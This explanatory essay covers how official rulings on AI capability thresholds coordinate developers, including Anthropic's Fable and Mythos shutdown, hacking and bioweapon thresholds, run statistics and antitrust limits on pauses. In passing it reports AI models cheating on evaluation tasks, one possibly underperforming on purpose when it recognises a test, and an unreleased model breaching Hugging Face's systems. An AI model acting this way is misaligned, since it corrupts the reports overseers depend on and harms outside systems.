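# How Official Rulings on AI Capability Thresholds Coordinate Competing Developers

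## Capability thresholds and who rules on them

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model becomes subject to extra duties or limits. Developers and governments sometimes disagree about whether a model has crossed one. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic thought the models were safe to sell. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the weakness behind the order was narrow and that other companies' public models could do the same things.

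A ruling is an authority's decision that a particular model is, or is not, over a threshold. Laws also call it a determination, designation or classification. The designated authority is the body that a law or order names to make the ruling. The June order was unusual by these definitions because, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the company could only infer which threshold its models had crossed.

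The idea of a threshold is older than AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $251 billion. Most risks rise smoothly, so a sharp cutoff will always look arbitrary in some cases near the line.

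### Setting the line, measuring the model, making the ruling

Arguments about thresholds often confuse three acts that different people can perform: setting a limit, measuring against it, and ruling on the result. A US statute, for example, limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, a laboratory tests a particular toy, and someone with legal power then decides whether that toy may be sold. That decision is nearly automatic because everyone accepts the test. AI has no equally settled test (Bommasani and colleagues note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation), so whoever rules on a model has to exercise judgement.

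Proposals that California's government published in November 2026 would have different bodies set standards, test models and order shutdowns. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed private organisations would turn those standards into test procedures, assess the models and give regulators unredacted findings. State officials could then order a dangerous model to stop, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature would have to pass the proposals before they became law. The federal arrangement under Executive Order 14409, which concerns hacking ability, is more concentrated. Federal agencies build a classified test, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision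 on each model, according to Hickok's (2026) reading of the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

Distinguishing these acts makes it easier to see what a dispute is about. In June, Anthropic objected mainly to the threshold and the way the ruling was made, so repeating the test would not have resolved its complaints. It had looked at a demonstration of the technique and agreed that the model found some software flaws. But it argued that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be enough to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It also said that a government power to block unsafe releases should rest on a transparent process set out in statute.

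### What a threshold can count

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10^26. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold of $100 million in training cost, but the governor vetoed it. Compute is an attractive measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know early which duties will apply. There are also fairly authoritative methods for calculating it.

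Compute is only a proxy for ability, and it is becoming a worse one. Better algorithms extract more ability from the same number of operations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that the early rules counted the computation for "pre-training", the first and once dominant stage of building a language model, whereas developers now get much of their improvement from later training and from letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold works best, if at all, as an easy first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

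The closer look usually applies a threshold of measured capability, which is a capability threshold in the strict sense. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and compare its score with a set level. The classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 is of this kind. Such a test is directly relevant to the danger that worries the government, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat it. But testers cannot score a model until it exists, which is too late for any rule about how the developer should have chosen its training data. The threshold is also of little use until the parties agree on how to run the test.

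Expected harm is a vaguer quantity. It is how bad the consequences of a model might be, weighted by how likely they are. California's proposed shutdown power would use this kind of threshold, since officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans lose control of the model. Officials can't measure expected harm directly, so they have to weigh test results, incidents and perhaps intelligence reports, and two competent officials could reach different conclusions.

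Thresholds can also be based on the number of users. The EU regulator may consider, among other criteria, whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a separate EU law on online platforms puts heavier duties on services with 45 million monthly users in the Union. User counts measure how many people a failure would reach. But they are unavailable before release, so they cannot be used to identify a model that is dangerous while still inside the laboratory. The developer of an open model, which anyone may download and run, may never learn how many users it has.

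Lawmakers could also set the threshold by company size, as many laws do to spare small businesses. Bommasani and colleagues advise against this for AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that a small firm can build a very influential model, and a headcount rule would cover large companies in other industries that are only trying AI out.

| What the threshold counts | An example | When the figure becomes available |
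|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act | Before training, as an estimate |
| Measured capability | The classified cyber line under Executive Order 14409 | After the developer has built the model |
| Expected harm | Imminent catastrophe, in California's proposal | Whenever the evidence turns up |
| Users | 10,000 registered business users, among the EU's criteria | After release |

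### What happens to a model over the line

The consequences of crossing a threshold range from light to severe. The mildest is notification, which means the developer tells the authority that the model exists or publishes certain facts about it. Testing is more demanding. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model above the threshold for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

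A threshold can also require safeguards, which are measures that make a capable model harder to misuse. Anthropic had voluntarily added safeguards to Fable 5 and kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to defeat them. It said the data retention policy had lost it goodwill.

Limited release goes further and restricts who may use the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted rollout in the summer of 2026, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy complains that nobody published the criteria for choosing which organisations got access. The most restrictive measure is a halt. The shutdown of Anthropic's two models lasted nineteen days, by De Mooy's count. California's version of a halt would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and to withdraw the order once the danger has passed.

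It would be sensible to match the severity of the consequence to the quality of the evidence. A rough proxy such as compute can justify a letter to the regulator, but it is a poor reason to switch off a product.

### The four possible deciders

By default, the developer decides whether its model has reached a capability threshold. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy in which they set thresholds and state what they will do when a model reaches them. The developer knows the model best because it has the training records, the full test results and the unreleased versions. But it also wants to sell the model, which gives it a reason to avoid any finding that would delay a sale, although it has a reputation to protect and doesn't want to cause a disaster.

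Developers that judge their own models sometimes show restraint. Anthropic has kept one model, Mythos Preview, out of general release and offers it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. But Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI as a warning, because companies alone decided whether it covered them and very few reported anything under it. Brundage and colleagues describe a related weakness in safety frameworks. Many set the level of unacceptable risk very high and are vague about how well the safeguards work, so outsiders have little definite to check.

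A private auditor is an outside organisation that examines the developer's claims. In the newest example, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor's knowledge depends on the access its contract allows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed test results and descriptions of safeguards for an Anthropic risk report, which is much more than the public sees. But Brundage and colleagues find that assessors seldom see a company's internal processes or the systems it uses only in-house.

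An auditor wants to be right, because it depends on its reputation, but it also wants to be rehired by the company it examines, which controls its access and often pays part of the bill. Brundage and colleagues fear a repeat of what happened in finance before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competing for clients gradually came to approve whatever those clients did. They want research into alternatives, such as payment by insurers or regulators, and admit that there is little evidence yet on which works. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) records new legislation to certify independent verification organisations and to hold AI auditors to standards of independence. Even a certified auditor's finding is a measurement, and it becomes a ruling only if a law or contract attaches consequences to it.

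A government agency can make binding rulings where a statute gives it the power. The current American example, the NSA Director's determination under Executive Order 14409, has a weaker basis because developers take part voluntarily. An agency can know things that no company does, such as which attacks a hostile state is preparing, and it can compare models from competing developers, but it will usually know less about any one model than the people who built it. The agency wants to prevent harm to the country, and would presumably take more blame for a disaster it allowed than for a useful product it delayed. Politics is also a factor. De Mooy worries that without published thresholds and deadlines, the American process will rest on relationships between officials and companies.

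Courts normally rule only after someone else has decided. Under California's proposal, a shutdown would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a judge to suspend it. A judge relies on what the two sides present and decides whether the authority had the power to act and adequate grounds for doing so, not whether the model is safe. Litigation over AI law has already begun, though it concerns whole statutes rather than individual rulings. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was suing to overturn Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and that the US Justice Department had joined the case.

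### Why a rival's conduct matters

A developer that holds back a new model because it suspects the model has crossed a capability threshold loses sales, and perhaps investors and staff. If a competitor releases an equally capable model a month later, customers will switch to it, and anyone who wants to misuse the capability can use that model instead. The first developer's restraint will then have improved safety very little. If competitors hold back at the same threshold, the developer loses much less and the public is safer. The decision therefore depends partly on what competitors will do, but the developer cannot see their internal work.

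In June, Anthropic complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could already do what had alarmed the government, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But if it was right about GPT-5.5, taking two models off the market did little to keep that ability away from attackers.

Competing developers do sometimes show restraint at the same time. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had weaker offensive hacking abilities, and that Alibaba had not published the weights (the internal settings that let others run and alter a model) of its latest flagship. The month before, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure.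 The proposal may well have contributed, but some of this caution would probably have come without any official position. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had carried out security reviews before a release in August, well ahead of the ministry's announcement, and American companies had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months.

A developer can plan around a rival's restraint only if it knows where the rival will stop. De Mooy points out that American export rules for encryption long stated the threshold openly, as a key length in bits, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. Any company could look up the number and know that its competitors could see the same one. The federal framework for AI models offered no such number. It was still unpublished in mid-October 2026, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell,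 among other things, which models it covered.

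## Why one model can fall on either side of a threshold

If the government published its threshold, competitors could all refer to it, but they could still disagree about whether a model crosses it. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for hacking ability, the second-highest level in its safety framework, and therefore added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack more often than GPT-5.5 did, but it crossed no hacking threshold because Anthropic's framework didn't have one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) makes this comparison and argues that a shared threshold would have triggered safeguards for both models at once. Anthropic did take the precaution of restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but its policy had no hacking threshold from which competitors could have predicted that restriction.

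### The wording

The three developers' hacking thresholds differ in kind as well as in height.

| Developer and level | What puts a model over the threshold | What an assessor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Ability |
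| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it devises and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
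| Anthropic | No hacking threshold in its main safety framework | Nothing |

Phrases such as "reasonably hardened" and "many" leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. Even the word "and" matters in OpenAI's High threshold, which covers automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents, has found 203 confirmed zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in open-source programs. A strict reader would object that this count concerns only discovery, while a cautious one would reply that exploitation tends to follow.

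DeepMind's wording raises a different problem, because a more capable model doesn't always cause more harm. A model that can break into company networks adds little expected harm if few attackers can get it, or if defenders use it first to fix their flaws. As Anterola and colleagues note, the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold and stay under DeepMind's. The link between ability and harm is loose even within OpenAI's framework. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scored the companies' policies, found no explicit link between that definition and OpenAI's capability thresholds.

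Developers also use different baselines for their biological weapons thresholds. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, and DeepMind's baseline assumes no generative AI. A model may therefore add a lot to what a 2021 search engine offers but little to what a 2023 chatbot does.

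The frameworks also change often. Anterola and colleagues compared version 3.0 of DeepMind's policy, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April. The update kept the wording of the hacking threshold and added a lower tier of "tracked" levels, which does not cover hacking. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still has no hacking threshold, although the company addresses California's legal definition of catastrophic risk in separate documents. OpenAI restated its Critical threshold in essentially the same terms in August, and later that month Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes the hacking risk differently, as lowering the barriers to large attacks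 or increasing their impact.

A developer can move a threshold by rewording it, without changing the model. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. In April 2026, the company conceded that Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already met this wording if read literally. It argued that the literal reading missed the risk it cared about, and judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised the wording to match that risk more closely. The threshold now covers models that can replace the scarce specialists a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording may well describe the risk better, but a threshold does not constrain a company very much if the company can rewrite it when a model literally meets it.

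Vaguely worded thresholds can sometimes be compared numerically. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". Anthropic's requires double the normal rate, which it explains as two years' progress in one. Anterola and colleagues show that both require the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three. Three months at five times the normal rate adds (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1 year of progress, and a year at double the rate adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year.

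Mythos Preview stays under the line set by the five-times rule. It scored 161 on an index that combines many tests, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the older trend of 16.4. The rate more than doubled, but the extra progress over those 134 days amounts to only about seven months' worth, short of the full year. However, Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects, provided that automated research plausibly explains much of it. Someone who thought the pace would last could have argued that Mythos Preview was over that threshold.

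### The test conditions

Even if the parties agree on the wording and choose a test, the score will depend on how they run it, including which harness they use. A harness is the software around a model that presents the task, provides tools and manages what information the model can see. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. If the threshold were 80%, the model would fall below it on the first harness and above it on the second.

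The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. But the higher score is probably more relevant to a safety threshold, because a determined attacker will use the best harness available.

METR's June 2026 results for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied much more. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust. Someone has to decide whether exploiting a loophole counts as failing the task, passing it or invalidating the run. A customer who wanted the work done would call it a failure, but an assessor worried about hacking might be more alarmed that the model found the loophole.

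The computing budget also affects the result. One widely used test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to Anterola and colleagues, performance on it rises by up to 59% when testers raise the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes the attack at 100 million tokens might therefore finish it with a larger budget. Anterola and colleagues specify a budget of 100 million tokens in their proposed threshold to make results comparable, but a well-funded attacker could use more.

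Scores are almost impossible to interpret when several test conditions change at once. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on part of CyberGym, a collection of real software flaws, using OpenAI's own harness. The best score in a 2025 study of all 1,507 tasks was about 20%. The models, tasks and harnesses all differed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects ability.

### Ten runs are not many

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview completed the attack on the simulated network in three of ten runs. In a later evaluation, the model completed it in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues use the later result as a success rate of about 60%, but ten runs give only a rough estimate.

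The standard "exact" method, also called the Clopper-Pearson method, finds the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes in ten attempts, the 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, and a model with a true rate of 65% would have the same chance of three or fewer. For six successes in ten, the interval is 26% to 88%.

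| Result on the simulated network | 95% interval | Over a 5% line? | Over a 25% line? | Over a 50% line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 0 of 10 | 0–31% | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| GPT-5.5, 2 of 10 | 3–56% | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
| Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Yes | Yes, just | Undecided |

The two Mythos Preview intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. The higher score could reflect a better version of the model, a change in the test or luck. A gap this large wouldn't be unusual even if the true rate had stayed the same (Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts, gives a p-value of 0.37). Anterola and colleagues write that Mythos Preview substantially exceeds GPT-5.5 on this test. That may be true, but comparing six out of ten with two out of ten gives a p-value of 0.17, and both models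 completed an average of 22 steps.

Their proposed lowest hacking threshold is a completion rate distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of the exact interval to be above zero so that a ruling doesn't depend on one lucky run. This precaution has no effect, because a single completion always puts the lower end above zero (0.25% for one success in ten). Perhaps one run should be enough, since a genuine completion proves that the model can do the task. The bigger danger is missing a capability that the model has. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has about a 35% chance of failing all ten and appearing to be under the threshold.

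More runs would narrow the interval but use more tokens. Sixty successes in 100 runs would give an interval of 49.7–69.7%, which still includes 50%, so even that result would not settle whether the model's success rate is above a 50% threshold. At 100 million tokens per run, that test would use up to 10 billion tokens.

Trials with human participants are even harder to repeat. Anthropic measured how much its models improved experts' scores on biological protocols, and had decided in advance to treat a doubling as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anterola and colleagues point out that the company gave no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.5's true effect was below 2. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. That may have been chance, or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed.

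### The bare model or the model with its safeguards

Assessors must choose whether to test a model with its safeguards switched on, and more runs can't settle that choice. Google DeepMind first assesses "inherent" risk, what the model could do without protective measures, to determine whether it has reached a critical capability level. It then assesses "residual" risk, what remains after the safeguards, to determine whether it may release the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

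Under both policies, a model can be over a capability threshold and still be fit to sell, so a regulator who announces that a model is over the threshold and a developer who insists that it is safe may both be right.

The case for judging the bare model is that safeguards can be removed or bypassed. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads published ones, may be able to remove the safeguards. Someone may also discover a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Safeguards for customers also don't limit what a model does inside the laboratory. For example, filters on a public chatbot would not have stopped the unreleased OpenAI model that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

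On the other side, most attackers can reach only the product that the developer sells, and a rule that ignored safeguards would give developers less reason to improve them. But it is hard to prove that safeguards work, because checking them takes much more cooperation from the company than repeating a hacking test does. Anterola and colleagues would want to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often misuse escapes monitoring, and how easily attackers take over legitimate accounts.

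It seems sensible to use the model without safeguards to decide which duties apply, and the product with safeguards to decide whether the developer has met them. DeepMind and OpenAI roughly do this already. A ruling that doesn't specify which one it covers makes arguments like the later one over Fable 5's safeguards more likely.

### What "cannot rule out" means

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had not found that Astra had crossed it, but it reversed the burden of proof and would treat the model as over the threshold until it had evidence to the contrary.

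The announcement led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and to monitor every use in which the model could act with tools. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold, and estimated that the new monitoring system required about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The delays and extra computing were not due only to the uncertainty about Astra, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach.

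OpenAI chose many of these measures at the time. The *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for a Critical model, but ailabwatch had noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet said how it would respond to that level. OpenAI committed itself to act when it said "cannot rule out", but it had not told outsiders in advance what it would do.

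OpenAI had taken this approach before, when it treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk without definitive evidence that it was. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model might reach High for hacking. One model had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and another had scored 76% in November. Similarly, in February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was under the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that it was getting harder and more subjective to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so that it wouldn't rely on that judgement alone.

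Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost every capable model, because no test reduces the probability to zero. Anyone who uses the phrase needs a probability below which they will proceed anyway, which they can choose with a simple calculation.

Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold. Let C be the cost of restricting a model that turns out to be under it, and L the loss from releasing one that turns out to be over it. Restriction is a mistake only if the model is under, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Release is a mistake only if the model is over, so its expected cost is p × L. Restriction is the better choice when

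p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

Two judges who have seen the same tests might both put p, the probability that a model is dangerous, at 20%. One thinks that missing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, so C = 1, L = 9, and her cut-off is 10%. She restricts the model because restriction has an expected loss of 0.8 and release has an expected loss of 1.8. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so C = 1, L = 1, and his cut-off is 50%. The expected loss from restriction is still 0.8, but the expected loss from release is now only 0.2, so he releases the model even though he agrees with her about the evidence.

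Further testing, however good, would end their disagreement only if it moved p below 10% or above 50%.

The rule also explains why a developer might sensibly add monitoring before deciding whether to withhold a model. Suppose monitoring costs a tenth as much as a full restriction and prevents the same loss. With L still at 9, the cut-off falls from 10% to about 1%. In reality, monitoring would prevent only part of the loss, so the cut-off would be somewhat higher. The rule also simplifies by treating every model over the threshold as equally dangerous and assuming that everyone assigns the same values to C and L. A developer bears most of C, while the public bears much of L, so even an honest developer may choose a higher cut-off than a regulator would.

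### Counting expected harm

The hard part of the rule is estimating L. Anterola and colleagues propose a method for quantifying the harm a model might cause. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They estimate how much AI would add to this harm, and adjust the result for how widely the developer releases the model.

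Their line for ransomware and similar takeovers of large company networks goes as follows. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million in harm per success, which comes to $100 billion. They then assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would bring 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed:

5,000 extra attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion of extra harm a year.

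If the developer sold access only to vetted customers, the authors would multiply the $12 billion in extra harm by 0.009, their guess at how much exposure would remain for this type of attacker, reducing it to $108 million. If the developer published the weights, the authors would instead double the $12 billion to $24 billion, because anyone could copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

The 60% success rate comes from AISI's six successes in ten attempts. Using the ends of the exact confidence interval for that rate would put the extra harm at about $5 billion and $18 billion. The paper also estimates the success rate by multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages of an attack. This gives 8.4%, which would reduce the extra harm to $1.7 billion. The paper acknowledges this sevenfold discrepancy but does not resolve it.

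Public access would add an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year across ten types of attack. Safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of that harm to bring it down to $1 billion, a figure taken from California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models. The law applies that figure to a single incident, not to a year's total.

But the total hardly depends on the test of hacking ability. By the paper's figures, the harm would still be about $49.9 billion, or fifty times the benchmark, if the model never completed the simulated attack, because most of the total comes from phishing and other common crime. The dollar figure therefore does little to separate Mythos Preview from weaker models, and the authors are right to base their proposed threshold on completing the attack instead.

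They acknowledge other weaknesses too. All the hacking parameters are illustrative. The baseline of $500 billion in worldwide cybercrime has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the figures for each type of attack to add up to that baseline. They have no source for the multipliers for different kinds of release. They also leave out the benefits of AI for defenders, which they think are greatest against the common crimes that make up most of the total. Their only strong claim is that public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range for the baseline, and even this depends on their guesses about how many extra attacks AI would bring.

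For biological weapons, the authors conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a threshold. Sophisticated attacks are so rare in modern times that researchers have almost nothing to check their estimates against. No single test covers the whole process, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has been validated across companies. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52%, while experts average about 22%. But an attack requires success at every stage, including physical ones where a chatbot helps less. If planning already succeeds half the time, perfect help with planning can at most double the overall probability of success, which would still be small if it was very small to begin with. The authors caution that laboratory automation is lowering the physical barriers, so this reassurance may not last.

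The companies already use fairly similar wording for the lower biological threshold, but they mainly lack evidence. For hacking, they have a usable test but no common threshold.

### What measurement can settle

More runs under the same conditions would show whether Mythos Preview completes the simulated attack 30% or 60% of the time. Audits could show how often safeguards fail, and trials with more participants could show whether a model doubles people's performance or falls just short. Developers with opposite interests ought to accept the same answers to these factual questions if they trust whoever collects the data.

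Research can show how much the choice of harness and budget changes the score, but someone still has to decide which score is official. The same is true of how to treat cheating and whether to judge the bare model or the product. Once an authority has made those choices, much of the remaining disagreement can be settled by counting. The ratio of C to L will remain contentious, because it depends on how much delay people will accept in exchange for safety. Better measurement only reduces the number of cases in which that ratio affects the decision.

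Developers admit that they use judgement. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic accepts that parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is good enough.

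## Why developers do not settle thresholds among themselves

The large developers could try to agree on common thresholds themselves. But their safety frameworks allow them to do less when a competitor does less, and American competition law makes it risky for them to promise one another to hold products back.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

When Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, it blamed "a collective action problem", in which all developers would be better off if they all took precautions, but each has reason to carry on without them if it expects the others to do so. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google DeepMind similarly says in its framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, that the framework would effectively reduce the risk to society "only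 if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anterola and colleagues add that OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account by assessing "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

Suppose a model with weak safeguards would cause $10 billion of expected harm a year if no comparable model were on the market. Its developer decides that this is too much and doesn't release it. A competitor then releases an equally capable model, also with weak safeguards, which causes the same $10 billion of expected harm. Releasing the first model would now add perhaps $1 billion, because most attackers already have what they need. If the developer considers $1 billion acceptable, it can release its model even though its threshold and test results haven't changed. The public would then face $11 billion of expected harm a year,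 even though the first developer considered $10 billion too much.

Even careful, honest developers will sometimes misjudge a model, because thresholds are vague and tests are noisy. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Developers use similar tests, so their mistakes are probably correlated and the real figure would be lower. If the other developers relax their safeguards in response to one such mistake, they all end up following the most lenient judgement.

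DeepMind's clause is milder because it describes how well safeguards work and doesn't by itself permit DeepMind to drop its own. DeepMind's hacking threshold also compares a model with a world without generative AI, so a competitor's release can't move a model back below the threshold. But a company has less reason to pay for safeguards if it thinks they achieve little unless competitors adopt them too.

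### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, described the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic has said it made its commitment regardless of whether other developers did the same.

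Version 3.0 separates the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. An appendix retains the promise to delay in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained that risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

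Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.4 says that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Both statements leave the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

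Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The federal government had also moved slowly. And some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to build. For example, the research institute RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

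One objection is that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hardest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among those that Anthropic abandoned. He also reports the defence from Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and thinks specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals work better. Readers disagree about what such promises originally meant. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter thought it would be odd to read an unstated exception for competitors into an earlier description of these promises, but noted that the same text included a concern that only responsible companies would comply.

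Anthropic's history gives the critics some support. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, so a company that moves first can sometimes get others to follow. But publishing a framework demands much less of a company than stopping development. In 2023, an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic's new policy probably describes more accurately what the company would do, but it gives competitors less to rely on.

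### The antitrust problem

Developers might escape this problem by agreeing to stop at the same threshold, but the agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or release products.

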